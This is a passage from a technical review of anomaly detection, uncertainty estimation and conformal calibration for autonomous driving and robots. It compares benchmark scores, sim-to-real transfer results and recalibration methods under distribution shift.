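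*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) lists scores for 12 methods on one dataset with pasted-in anomalies and two with real ones. The table gives each method's average precision, with its rank in brackets. Average precision is high when the pixels with the highest anomaly scores really are anomalous. The Fishyscapes scores come from the small public validation sets, which have 30 images for Static and 100 for Lost and Found.

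| Method | Trained on pasted objects | Static (pasted) | Lost and Found (real) | RoadAnomaly (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 95.2 (1) | 69.4 (4) | 79.7 (2) |
| RPL+CoroCL | Yes | 92.5 (2) | 70.6 (2) | 71.6 (6) |
| PEBAL | Yes | 92.1 (3) | 58.8 (8) | 45.1 (8) |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 76.2 (4) | 69.8 (3) | 64.0 (7) |
| RbA-OE | Yes | 75.5 (5) | 70.8 (1) | 85.4 (1) |
| SynBoost | No | 66.4 (6) | 60.6 (7) | 41.8 (9) |
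| Road-aware filter | No | 65.4 (7) | 67.4 (5) | 75.3 (4) |
| RbA | No | 59.1 (8) | 61.0 (6) | 78.5 (3) |
| Maskomaly | No | 53.1 (9) | 17.2 (11) | 73.2 (5) |
| SML | No | 48.7 (10) | 36.6 (9) | 25.8 (10) |
| MaxLogit | No | 28.0 (11) | 18.8 (10) | 24.4 (11) |
| Maximum softmax | No | 14.2 (12) | 6.0 (12) | 20.6 (12) |

The detectors' ranks are easier to compare across datasets than their scores, because random guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which is about 0.2% on Lost and Found and 10% on RoadAnomaly.

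A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The methods' ranking on the pasted set has a correlation of 0.77 with their ranking on Lost and Found and 0.56 with their ranking on RoadAnomaly. Much of this agreement comes from the three methods at the bottom of the table, which do badly almost everywhere. Among the other nine, the correlations drop to 0.50 and −0.05. Results on the pasted set can identify a poor method, but they are a bad guide to which of the better methods will do best on RoadAnomaly.

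Pasting cannot fully explain the differences in ranking, because the methods also rank differently on the two real sets. The correlation between those sets is 0.69 for all 12 methods and 0.45 for the best nine, slightly lower than between the pasted set and Lost and Found. Lost and Found shares its recording setup with Cityscapes, the source of the pasted set's backgrounds, whereas the RoadAnomaly photographs come from many places and cameras. A change of camera and place may affect the rankings as much as a change from pasted to real objects. With so few methods, these correlations are rough estimates.

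There is better evidence that training on pasted objects gives a method an advantage on tests that also use them. The five methods trained this way take the top five places on Static, where the objects are pasted, but places 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 on RoadAnomaly, where they are real. One of the five, RbA-OE, is RbA with pasted objects added to its training. When both are set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels, RbA-OE wrongly flags 80% fewer ordinary pixels than RbA on Static, 41% fewer on Lost and Found and 42% fewer on RoadAnomaly. Training on pasted objects therefore helped with real anomalies too, but the pasted test overstated the benefit.

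Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, argue that training images with pasted-in objects encourage overfitting because the objects' position, size and lighting are often wrong. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, add that a detector trained on foreign objects learns to look for unusual textures. It may then miss a traffic cone in the lane, which is dangerous there but familiar from the roadside. They moved objects that already appear in Cityscapes onto the road, so that the detector could not identify them by texture or lighting. Adding 6,000 such images to the training data raised average precision on RoadAnomaly from 92.1 to 94.1, although some of that gain may come from having more data.

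Scores on real images have risen quickly. PEBAL, a method from 2022, has an average precision of 92.1 on pasted objects, but 49.1 on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan and 5.0 on the obstacle track. *LARAD* reaches 96.6 and 90.6 on those two tracks. But false alarms are still much more common in images with real anomalies than in those with pasted ones. When set to detect 95% of anomalous pixels, *LARAD* flags 0.04% of ordinary pixels on Static, where the anomalies are pasted, 4.0% on RoadAnomaly (about 33,000 pixels per photograph) and 11.6% on Lost and Found, where many obstacles are tiny. The false alarms included distant mountains, which are absent from the training scenes. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports the same pattern for another recent method, which flags 2.3% on Static and 12.9% on RoadAnomaly.

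A high score on one real dataset doesn't guarantee a high score on another, either. PixOOD, also from 2026, has the highest average precision that Mu and colleagues list for both Lost and Found (93.6) and RoadAnomaly (96.4). On the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, which reuses some of RoadAnomaly's pictures, its average precision is 68.9 and it flags 54% of ordinary pixels. Xia and colleagues collected 468 web photographs, 218 of them taken in conditions such as rain, fog or darkness, and found that leading detectors did much worse in those conditions.

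Published scores for the same method can also conflict. Mask2Anomaly scores 69.4 on Lost and Found in Yan and Elger's table but 46.0 in *LARAD*. With the lower score, Mask2Anomaly would rank eighth on this real dataset, although it is the best method on pasted objects.

### Unfamiliar to the model or harmful to the task?

All these benchmarks score a detector on finding strange objects, but a strange object matters to a robot only if it leads to a worse decision. Sinha and colleagues therefore want engineers to judge the competence of the whole system, including how the planner and controller handle a model's mistakes. A model may handle a new kind of input well but fail on a rare input from its training distribution. Competence also depends on the task, so for a delivery drone, engineers might measure it by how well the drone lands.

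The usual ways of scoring detectors do not penalize them for flagging unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) uses two such scores on images with added blur, noise or snow. In the first, the detector should flag every altered image. In the second, it should separate altered images that the classifier gets wrong from unaltered ones that it gets right. Suppose the pavement robot's model is right on 90 of 100 snowy frames, and a detector flags all 100 and no clear ones. The detector gets a perfect score both ways, even though 90 of its flags would slow the robot down needlessly. The second score does not count those 90 because it leaves out altered images that the model gets right.

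Some benchmarks now base their labels partly on what matters for driving. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan counts any object on the road as an obstacle, familiar or not. Xia and colleagues label an unknown object as an anomaly only if it is on the road or could move there, and is large or heavy enough to affect the car. They exclude roadside billboards and small twigs from scoring, so a detector is not penalized for flagging a twig, even though braking for twigs would make the car drive worse.

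The argument for warning from the input alone is that a robot has to predict harm with the same models that may be failing. Suppose the vision model labels a fallen scooter "path clear" with a confidence of 0.98. The planner then predicts a safe run, so a monitor that relies on the planner's predictions won't raise an alarm. A detector that uses the raw image might still flag it as unusual. It can also be ready before deployment, because it needs no examples of failures.

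Nguyen and colleagues argue for such early warning by citing the June 2026 recall of nearly 3,900 Waymo robotaxis, after cars missed ramp-closure signs and drove into motorway construction zones in more than a dozen incidents. Each recall fixes one kind of scene, they say, so a car needs a general warning that a scene is beyond its competence, early enough to hand over to a person or a more capable system. The recall shows why a warning would be valuable, but a detector might not have given one, because a closed ramp can look quite ordinary.

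The evidence of harm needed to justify an alarm depends on how the robot responds to it. If one flagged frame in 100 would otherwise lead to a collision, slowing down for all 100 is probably worth it, but stopping to call an operator each time probably isn't. An input detector is good enough for deciding when to slow down, but calling an operator requires evidence about the task. Sinha and colleagues propose to get that evidence from sensors and components throughout the system, before a failure occurs.

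### Digital twins and a real humanoid

A digital twin can supply some of that evidence by predicting how the robot should behave. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) describes twins for robots that change their own plans when conditions change. Each twin is a neural network that forecasts the robot's next states and then reconstructs its own forecast. A large reconstruction error marks the forecast as unfamiliar. The twin also uses dropout to estimate how uncertain the forecast is. The thresholds for reconstruction error and uncertainty come from ordinary data, for example the mean plus three standard deviations.

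Isaku and colleagues tested one twin on a ferry disturbed by wind, waves and currents, and the other on a wheeled service robot whose position readings became noisy for 80 seconds. The AUROC was 0.975 for the ferry and 0.965 for the robot. A simple detector based only on forecasting error did about as well on the robot, with an AUROC of 0.966, but when set to detect 95% of unfamiliar cases, it raised false alarms on 12% of ordinary ones, compared with 6% for the twin. The robot's twin was confident in all its judgements, including the wrong ones, which the researchers consider a possible sign of overconfidence.

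Both machines existed only in simulators, so each twin was a copy of a simulation. An earlier study, *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025), reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 on five vessels, also all simulated. These results do not test the move to a real machine, where a twin is most likely to mislead. When a real robot departs from its twin's forecast, the robot may have met something new, or the twin may model the robot incorrectly. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) warns that a twin calibrated only at design time can become inaccurate when the environment changes.

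Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, tested a simulation-trained detector on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Their network learned from simulated runs how the robot's joint and motion readings normally behave. Fifty times a second, it calculates how improbable each reading is. It raises an alarm if a single reading is far more improbable than the worst case seen during calibration, or if the readings are too improbable on average.

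The detector's alarm thresholds can be set using simulated or real runs. With simulated runs, any lasting difference between the simulator and the robot can set off the alarm, which helps engineers find faults in the transfer. With real runs, those differences count as normal, and the detector reacts only to new ones. For the hardware test, Munn and colleagues set the thresholds using three ordinary one-minute runs of the real robot. They then recorded 15 ordinary runs and 63 with problems such as pushes, collisions, extra loads and motor failures.

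| Detector | Problems detected, of 63 | False alarms, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with a check for out-of-range readings | 56 | 1 |
| RAPT | 54 | 1 |
| LSTM-VAE | 18 | 2 |
| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |
| Isolation Forest | 16 | 2 |

All five detectors had learned from the same simulated data, so training in simulation does not by itself determine whether a detector will work. With three minutes of real data, RAPT detected 89% of the problems, though only on one robot over a short period. Its false-alarm rate is much less certain, because one false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. Munn and colleagues had compared the detectors in simulation at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the real rate is no higher, they would need about 600 ordinary runs without a false alarm.

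## Does a robot's uncertainty hold when it acts on real hardware?

On real hardware, a robot's uncertainty can still be higher in risky situations than in safe ones, but the overall level of uncertainty often changes, so an alarm threshold set elsewhere may fail. Most of the tests so far, including those of anomaly detectors, scored predictions on fixed images. When predictions drive a robot, each error also changes what the robot sees next, so the mix of inputs depends on its motors as well as its camera.

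Suppose the pavement robot's vision model is right on 95% of frames from the middle of the pavement and 70% of frames from beside the kerb, always with a confidence of 0.9. Each wrong answer in the middle sends the robot to the kerb, where in simulation it has a 20% chance per frame of getting back. In the long run it spends 20% of its time beside the kerb, so the model is right on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90% of frames and its ECE is zero. If real motors respond more slowly and the chance of getting back drops to 5%, the robot spends half its time beside the kerb. Accuracy falls to 82.5% while confidence stays at 0.9, so the ECE rises to 0.075, even if the simulator renders every view perfectly. A test on recorded frames would miss this, because the recording fixes the mix of views.

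Calculating the uncertainty also takes time. A simulator can pause for the calculation, but a real robot keeps moving. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector called STAC in simulation. STAC samples 256 possible plans at every step and checks whether successive plans agree. This took 1.45 seconds per step, so the paper left STAC out of its tests on real robots. At 1.5 metres per second, the pavement robot would travel more than two metres in that time.

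An alarm that checks every frame also needs a very low false-alarm rate. At 20 frames per second, a rate of 0.1% per frame causes a false alarm every 50 seconds on average, and a rate of 5% causes one every second. A stopped robot keeps the same view, so if it waits for its uncertainty to drop, it may never restart. If the hardware lowers the robot's uncertainty, the alarm may never sound.

### A small car and its digital twin

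In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) measured how uncertainty differs between a simulated car and a real one. They drove a 1:16-scale electric car around an 11-metre indoor track, and its digital twin around a simulated copy. They matched the two cameras' height, field of view and frame rate, limited the speed to about 5 km/h, and included no traffic.

The study tested DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, three network designs that steer from camera images. It trained each design twice, once on 30 laps of human driving in the simulator and once on 30 such laps on the real track. It therefore compares pairs of networks rather than following one network from simulation to reality. All six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

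The researchers measured uncertainty as the variance of the steering angles across repeated runs on the same image with dropout. They used 64 runs per image in the simulator but 16 on the car, which had limited memory and had to process about 20 images per second. Fewer runs make each uncertainty estimate noisier but should not raise the average.

The real car could not measure its position in the lane, so the researchers trained another network to estimate it from images. They used CycleGAN to redraw simulated images, whose lane positions were known, in the style of real ones, and trained the network on the results. On 6,638 labelled real images, the network's average error was 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the track's width.

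Steering angles in the simulator and on the real track were statistically indistinguishable for all three designs, but lane position and uncertainty differed. The table shows the size of these differences as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Network | Difference in lane position | Rise in uncertainty on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Small | Negligible |
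| Chauffeur | Large | Small |
| Epoch | Negligible | Large |

The real car took a more jagged path than the simulated one, a difference that a tester comparing only steering angles would have missed. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisier images and mechanical delays caused the jagged path, and that changes in lighting may also have raised the uncertainty.

### A warning or a broken threshold

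A rise in uncertainty is a useful warning if it is largest where the robot drives worst, but this was not the case across these three networks. Epoch's uncertainty rose most although its lane position hardly changed, while Chauffeur's rose only a little although its lane position changed most. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers also did not compare uncertainty with the size of the steering errors, so their results show that uncertainty changed but not whether it was calibrated in simulation or on real hardware.

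A rise in uncertainty that is the same everywhere is no use as a warning, but it still makes a threshold set in simulation unreliable, as camera noise did for the pavement robot's detector of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose uncertainty follows a bell curve with the same spread in simulation and reality, and 5% of ordinary simulated frames exceed the threshold. About 7% of ordinary real frames would exceed it after a small rise (a Cohen's d of 0.2) and about 20% after a large one (0.8), even if the car drove just as well.

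An engineer can correct a uniform rise in uncertainty by resetting the alarm threshold on ordinary real laps. This is risky if the rise comes mainly from frames with glare, where the car also steers worse. If the laps used for resetting include glare, the new threshold may be too high for the alarm to go off when it should.

### Which test results carried over

Stocco and colleagues also altered the camera images while the cars were driving. They tested each of the three networks with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths, for a total of 285 one-lap tests in each setting. The table shows the number of laps in which the car left the track and did not recover.

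| Corruption | Laps in each setting | Failures in the simulator | Failures on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 39 | 41 |
| Weather | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 6 | 8 |
| Blur | 75 | 36 | 57 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 21 | 36 |
| All | 285 | 152 | 191 |

Noise, weather and resolution caused nearly the same total number of failures in the simulator and on the real track, but blur and lighting caused many more on the real track. Individual tests agreed less often than these totals suggest. The researchers scored each lap by whether the car recovered and how early it failed. The scores were equal in 165 of the 285 tests (58%), worse on the real track in 76 and worse in the simulator in 44.

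Tests with adversarial patterns, which are small image changes calculated to mislead a network, had the opposite bias. Of the 36 tests, 20 had the same score in both settings and 16 scored worse in the simulator. Stocco and colleagues think the variability of real images makes these attacks less effective.

Uncertainty in the simulator helped predict which simulated passes would become real failures. The researchers examined 86 conditions that a network had passed in the simulator, 25 of which led to a failure on the real track. Among the 42 conditions with uncertainty above the median, 21 led to a real failure, compared with 4 of the other 44. Higher uncertainty therefore indicated higher real risk, although the level of uncertainty differed between the simulator and the real track. The median worked as a threshold because the researchers both calculated and applied it in the simulator.

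Stocco and colleagues propose repeating only the 42 uncertain conditions on the real track. This would miss four of the 21 conditions that led to a severe failure, or 19%. They report missing 5% of severe failures, but four is 5% of all 86 conditions. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that physical tests on scaled-down cars do not by themselves show that results transfer to full-size vehicles.

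### Driving alarms tested only in a simulator

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested the same kind of uncertainty as an alarm. They used ordinary drives to set a threshold, then checked whether the uncertainty exceeded it in the seconds before a car left the road. The test data contained more than 250 failures, caused by conditions such as snow and darkness or by faults that researchers had inserted into the driving network.

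The best version scored 94% on a measure that gives more weight to catching failures than to avoiding false alarms. Ensembles of DAVE-2 networks caught most failures without any false alarms. Ensembles and dropout detected 6% to 15% more failures than two earlier alarms, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle flags camera images that a network trained on ordinary driving reconstructs badly, and ThirdEye uses maps of the image regions that most influence the driving network.

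All of these tests used the Udacity driving simulator, where researchers had also developed SelfOracle and ThirdEye. The absence of false alarms is the result most likely to change on a real car, because it depends on the level of uncertainty during ordinary driving. It is encouraging that DAVE-2's dropout uncertainty rose only negligibly on the small car, but that network had learned from real images, and Stocco and colleagues did not test ensembles.

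### Handing over to a hand-written controller

An engineer can also do without an alarm threshold by letting the uncertainty decide how much each of two controllers contributes. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, blended a policy trained in simulation with a slower but dependable hand-written controller. The policy's uncertainty comes from an ensemble. For the hand-written controller, they add random sensor noise to its inputs and measure how much its commands vary, with a minimum set by hand. The average command is then

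w × policy command + (1 − w) × hand-written command, where w = σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_p²).

Here σ_p and σ_h are the standard deviations of the policy's and the hand-written controller's commands. Suppose the policy's command is 0.20 metres per second and the hand-written controller's is 0.05, with σ_h = 0.10. In a familiar corridor with σ_p = 0.05, the policy's weight is 0.8 and the robot moves at 0.17 metres per second. In an unfamiliar corridor with σ_p = 0.30, the weight is 0.1 and the speed is 0.065. If the move to hardware doubled σ_p in the familiar corridor, the speed would drop to 0.125. The robot would be slower than necessary, but it would not stop constantly as it might with a fixed threshold. The blend protects less against an overconfident policy, because a σ_p that is too small gives the policy most of the weight.

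Rana and colleagues tested the blend on a wheeled robot in a cluttered office and on a robot arm reaching for ten goals, without further training on the hardware.

| Controller | Office route 1 | Office route 2 | Arm reached its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 274 seconds | 277 seconds | 98.2% |
| Policy trained in simulation | Collision | Collision | 78.6% |
| Blend | 135 seconds | 117 seconds | 98.2% |

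On the office routes, the blend was about twice as fast as the hand-written controller and also faster than a carefully tuned standard navigation program, which took 263 and 258 seconds. The ensemble's uncertainty was high where the policy had crashed on its own, so the hand-written controller took over there. On the arm, a measure of how freely the arm could move from its joint positions was 33% higher on average with the blend than with the hand-written controller. In a closer look at three goals outside the training region, the policy alone failed every time, while the blend reached all three.

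These results show that the blend can work on hardware, but not how much the uncertainty contributed. The policy in the blend had trained together with the hand-written controller, but the policy tested alone had not. Rana and colleagues also did not try a blend with fixed weights. Goals outside the training region would have been unfamiliar in the simulator too, so the arm's success on them is weak evidence about the sim-to-real gap. The office test also covered only two routes.

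### Failure alarms for robot arms

More recent alarms monitor robots that handle objects. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small network, trained on both successful and failed runs, computes a failure score from the model's internal features. Xu and colleagues instead trained their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs, so it flags runs that differ from them.

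Both studies report results from simulation and from real robot arms. In the table, AUROC measures how well failed runs are distinguished from successful ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so a detector that flags every run scores 50%.

| Test | Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, tasks used in training | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.87 |
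| *SAFE*, new tasks | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Xu and colleagues, best score in each setting | Balanced accuracy | 76% | 74% |

Neither study transferred a detector from simulation to a real robot. The researchers trained and calibrated the real-robot detectors on real runs, so the table compares performance in the two settings but does not measure transfer between them. *SAFE* lists transfer from simulation to reality as an open question.

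Real hardware did not by itself make failures harder to detect. On tasks used in training, the *SAFE* detector did slightly better on the real robot than in simulation, but it did much worse on new real tasks. The simulated figures average over several models, but π0-FAST, the one model type tested in both settings, also showed a larger drop on new tasks on the real robot. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.80 in simulation and from 0.87 to 0.64 on the real robot. *SAFE* suggests that the 13 real tasks, which range from closing a drawer to unfolding a cloth, were more varied, so their failures were less alike.

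The thresholds were less reliable than the rankings. *SAFE* set them by conformal prediction, using successful runs of familiar tasks, to limit how often a successful run raises an alarm. On new tasks, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on the real robot and in two of the four simulated tests, so changing the task was enough to break the guarantee even within a simulator.

Xu and colleagues aimed for false alarms on at most 5% of successful runs. In simulation, thresholds set under ordinary conditions still worked after they moved the camera by 10 centimetres partway through a run. On the real robot, they started one task with a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, and another with a towel of a new colour. For most of the scores they tried, the same kind of threshold then flagged most runs as failures. The robot folded the crumpled towel successfully in 29 of 50 runs, so an alarm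 that flagged every run would catch all 21 failures but also interrupt 29 successes.

Some of those alarms may have been reasonable. Xu and colleagues observed that successful runs in the changed conditions were often slow or jerky, and suggest that these should perhaps count as failures. Thresholds set with successful runs from the new conditions worked better, but an engineer would have to collect such runs for every new condition. The real changes may also have been harder than the simulated camera movement.

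### Predicting the robot's next movement

A planner also needs to know how far the robot's next position could be from the predicted one. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (Marques and Berenson, 2024) introduces LUCCa, a method for estimating this. It starts with a bell-curve prediction of the robot's next position and speed, then uses conformal prediction to calculate how much wider the curve should be. A decision tree divides the combinations of position, speed and command into groups, and each group gets its own widening factor. Because position is one of the inputs, LUCCa needs calibration data from the place where the robot will work.

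Marques and Berenson's later method, OCULAR, uses a camera's view of the ground instead of position, so data from one icy road can help on another. In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), they compared OCULAR with their earlier method on four simulated maps. The table shows coverage at a 90% target.

| Method | Ordinary ground | Slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
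| No calibration | 90% | 6% |
| One factor for the whole map | 100% | 62–72% |
| LUCCa | 91% | 93–94% |
| OCULAR | 91% | 91–94% |

A single factor was too large for ordinary ground and too small for slippery ground. On ordinary ground, it typically made the prediction regions 40 to 53 times as large as necessary. OCULAR did about as well as LUCCa, even though it used no data from the test map.

Marques and Berenson tested neither method on a physical robot. In both papers, the robot is a simulated point that accelerates across a plane. For OCULAR, they also attached a virtual camera to it in the simulator Isaac Sim. Slippery ground increased the robot's movement by the same factor, 1.3, on every map. OCULAR's results therefore show that calibration can transfer between simulated terrains with the same physics. Its guarantee covers only one step of a plan and assumes that ice is equally slippery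 everywhere. OCULAR also assumes that the robot knows its own position and speed.

Calibration data would be harder to collect on a real robot than in simulation. For each test on the flat maps, OCULAR used between 176,000 and 242,000 simulated movements, spread evenly over positions, speeds and commands. A real robot recording one movement every 0.05 seconds would need about two and a half to three and a half hours to collect that many. Its data would not cover the combinations of position, speed and command evenly, and successive movements would not be exchangeable.

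The coverage figures also come from an even spread of situations, whereas a planner chooses where the robot goes. If dry paving and paving with a thin layer of wet leaves look the same on camera, the same widening factor applies to both. Coverage can then fall below its target on a route mostly covered in wet leaves, even though neither the ground nor the prediction model has changed.

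## Can calibration be restored, and how much real data does it take?

An engineer can bring coverage back to within a few percentage points of its target with about 100 labelled examples from the deployment conditions. With less real data, the engineer has to make assumptions about how reality differs from the simulator, and these are hard to check. The table lists the main remedies.

| Remedy | Real data needed | Main assumption |
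|---|---|---|
| Robust conformal prediction | None | The shift stays below a known limit |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Unlabelled inputs | Simulated and real inputs overlap, and only their frequencies differ |
| Pseudo-labels | Unlabelled inputs | Where the model's answers are wrong, it is at least uncertain |
| Density-aware recalibration | Unlabelled inputs | Unfamiliar inputs need the same kind of correction as before |
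| Adaptive conformal inference | Labels that arrive during operation | Each label arrives soon after the prediction |
| Recalibration | Labelled examples collected in advance | The examples match the conditions of use |

### No real data: assuming a limit on the shift

Robust conformal prediction assumes a limit on the distance between simulation and reality, then widens the prediction sets enough for the worst case within that limit. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robust Validation* that the worst-case threshold is an ordinary conformal threshold at a higher coverage level. Under the earlier bound for total variation distance, real coverage is at least the simulated coverage minus the distance, so an engineer who wants 90% coverage and assumes a shift of at most 0.05 calibrates at 95%.

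*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the smallest calibration set that produces a finite threshold. The last column of the next table uses this formula.

| Assumed limit on the shift | Level for a 90% target | Simulated examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.09 | 99% | 99 |
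| 0.10 or more | 100% | No number is enough |

At a limit of 0.10, a tenth of real cases could have higher scores than any simulated example, so only a set containing every possible answer is guaranteed to include the correct one 90% of the time. Below that limit, the extra simulated examples take little effort to generate, but a few with very large scores can make the sets much wider.

Other ways of stating the limit avoid this sudden breakdown. Cauchois and colleagues use measures that grow steeply when some scores become much more common. One such measure is the variance V of the weights, where a weight is how much more common a score is in reality than in the simulator. If c is the simulated coverage, then

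real coverage ≥ c − √(V × c × (1 − c)).

With the variance of 1.78 from the harsh-light example, a 90% target requires calibrating at 99.5%, which takes about 200 simulated examples. The resulting threshold is very strict but finite. The assumption is also stronger, because no finite V exists if real images produce scores that never occur in simulation.

*When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies robust conformal prediction to safe planning, also describes a limit based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which lets every score move by a small amount and a small share of scores move anywhere. If every error were 2 pixels larger on real photographs than on renders, the total variation distance could be close to 1, but this limit would add only 2 pixels to the threshold.

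### Where the limit comes from

None of these methods gives the engineer the limit. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate plausible shifts but call it "still heuristic". An experiment they cite suggests that a limit of 0.10 is optimistic. Other researchers collected new test photographs for ImageNet, a standard image collection, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Published models lost more than 11 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs, so the total variation distance between the two collections must be above 0.11. Both collections contain only real photographs, and a renderer's images are likely to differ from real ones even more.

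Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm that carries a box past a human inspector. Between calibration and testing, they shifted the range of the box's starting positions by one centimetre along each of two axes. That shift alone put the two sets of starting positions about 0.10 apart, which would use up almost all of the allowance for a 90% target. They aimed for 80% and instead measured the distance between the two sets of prediction errors, which was 0.05 to 0.08. In a simpler example with a simulated F-16 aircraft, where the distance was 0.14, only the robust version of their direct method reached the 80% target.

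Zhao and colleagues estimated the distance for the arm by comparing 800 runs from each setting. An engineer with 800 labelled runs from the real setting would not need a limit on that distance, because far fewer are enough to recalibrate directly. Zhao and colleagues made the estimate only to validate their method, and they suggest treating the limit as a tuning parameter in practice. The guarantee then depends on how well the engineer guesses the limit.

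The SPEED+ photographs show how a wrong guess about the distance can go unnoticed. Suppose an engineer wanted 90% coverage from the landmark network of Chenni and colleagues, assumed the distance was at most 0.05, and so calibrated at 95%. Coverage was over 96% on both sets of photographs, so the method would have seemed to work, even though the true distance was at least 0.60. If the engineer had instead aimed for 80% coverage and assumed a limit of 0.10, they would have calibrated at 90% and got only 66% coverage on the sunlamp photographs.

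### Unlabelled real data: weighting the simulated examples

Unlabelled real images show which conditions are common in reality, so an engineer can give more weight to simulated examples from those conditions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to do this in conformal prediction:

1. Give each calibration example a weight equal to how much more common its input is in reality than in the simulator.
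2. Weight the new input in the same way, and give it an infinite score because its true score is unknown.
3. Divide every weight by the total, so that the shares add up to 1.
4. Sort the examples by score and add up their shares, starting from the smallest score, until the sum reaches 90%. The score at that point is the threshold.

Suppose the pavement robot's scores now vary from frame to frame but are always higher in harsh light than in diffuse light. Of 99 simulated calibration frames, 90 have diffuse light and 9 have harsh light. The ordinary threshold is the 90th-lowest score, which is the highest diffuse one, so the prediction sets miss the truth in every harsh frame. On the real pavement, where half of the frames have harsh light, coverage is about 50%.

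For a new harsh frame, with weights of 0.56 for diffuse frames and 5 for harsh ones, the diffuse frames together get half of the total weight, and the 9 harsh calibration frames and the new frame get 5% each. The cumulative weight reaches 90% at the eighth harsh score. The sets now contain the truth in every diffuse frame and in 80% of harsh ones, or exactly 90% overall.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data. At a 90% target, an artificial covariate shift lowered average coverage to 82.2%, and weighting raised it to 90.8%. With weighting, coverage varied more from split to split than it had without a shift, because weighting reduces the effective sample size. The researchers could use exact weights because they had created the shift themselves.

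The method stops being useful when real conditions are rare in the simulator. If only 1 of the 99 calibration frames had harsh light, its weight would be about 50. For a new harsh frame, the diffuse frames together, the single harsh frame and the new frame would each hold about 33% of the total weight. The new frame's share is assigned an infinite score, so the finite scores cover only 67% of the weight, short of the 90% target, and the set has to include every answer. This is reasonable, since one harsh frame can't support a claim about 90% of harsh frames, but it gives the planner no information.

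Even a very rare condition can weaken some guarantees. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies guarantees for the particular calibration set an engineer has drawn, rather than for an average over all possible sets. In one of its examples, the weight is about 21 in a small region and 0.99 everywhere else. Any guarantee that scales with the largest weight is then as weak as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller. By the rule of thumb based on the mean squared weight, the set would lose less than a third of its effective size.

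Angelopoulos and colleagues state the theorem for weighted conformal prediction with a finite weight for every possible input, so the simulator must be able to produce any input that can occur in reality. Dolgov lists the method as future work for spacecraft but points out that it needs simulated and real images to overlap, which they barely do. Cauchois and colleagues add that the weights are hard to estimate for high-dimensional inputs, and that pure covariate shift is no more plausible than other kinds of shift.

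### Unlabelled real data: the model's own answers

Another option is to treat the model's answers on real images as correct labels and calibrate on these pseudo-labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* explains why the simplest version gives too little coverage. The model's own answer always has the lowest score of any label, so the threshold comes out too low. With the paper's score, each set contains at most one label, so coverage can't exceed the model's accuracy.

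The paper's remedy is to keep the pseudo-label where the model is confident and replace it with a random label where it is uncertain. Random labels tend to have higher scores, so the threshold rises. Labelled examples from the original setting determine how uncertain the model must be before a label is replaced. The table shows coverage at an 80% target on images with altered appearance and added noise, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

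| Test images | Original calibration | Pseudo-labels | Pseudo-labels, some random | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 classes, mild shift | 75% (4.5) | 42% (0.8) | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |
| Photographs, 10 classes, medium shift | 52% (0.9) | 49% (0.8) | 91% (3.8) | 80% (2.3) |
| Handwritten digits, strong shift | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |

Plain pseudo-labels did worse than no correction on both sets of photographs. Adding random labels raised coverage everywhere, but left it well above the target on the photographs and far below it on the digits. An engineer without true labels could not tell whether coverage was too high or too low. The paper proves a lower limit on coverage that depends on the model's errors and the size of the shift, assuming that the mix of labels stays the same. This limit can be well below the target.

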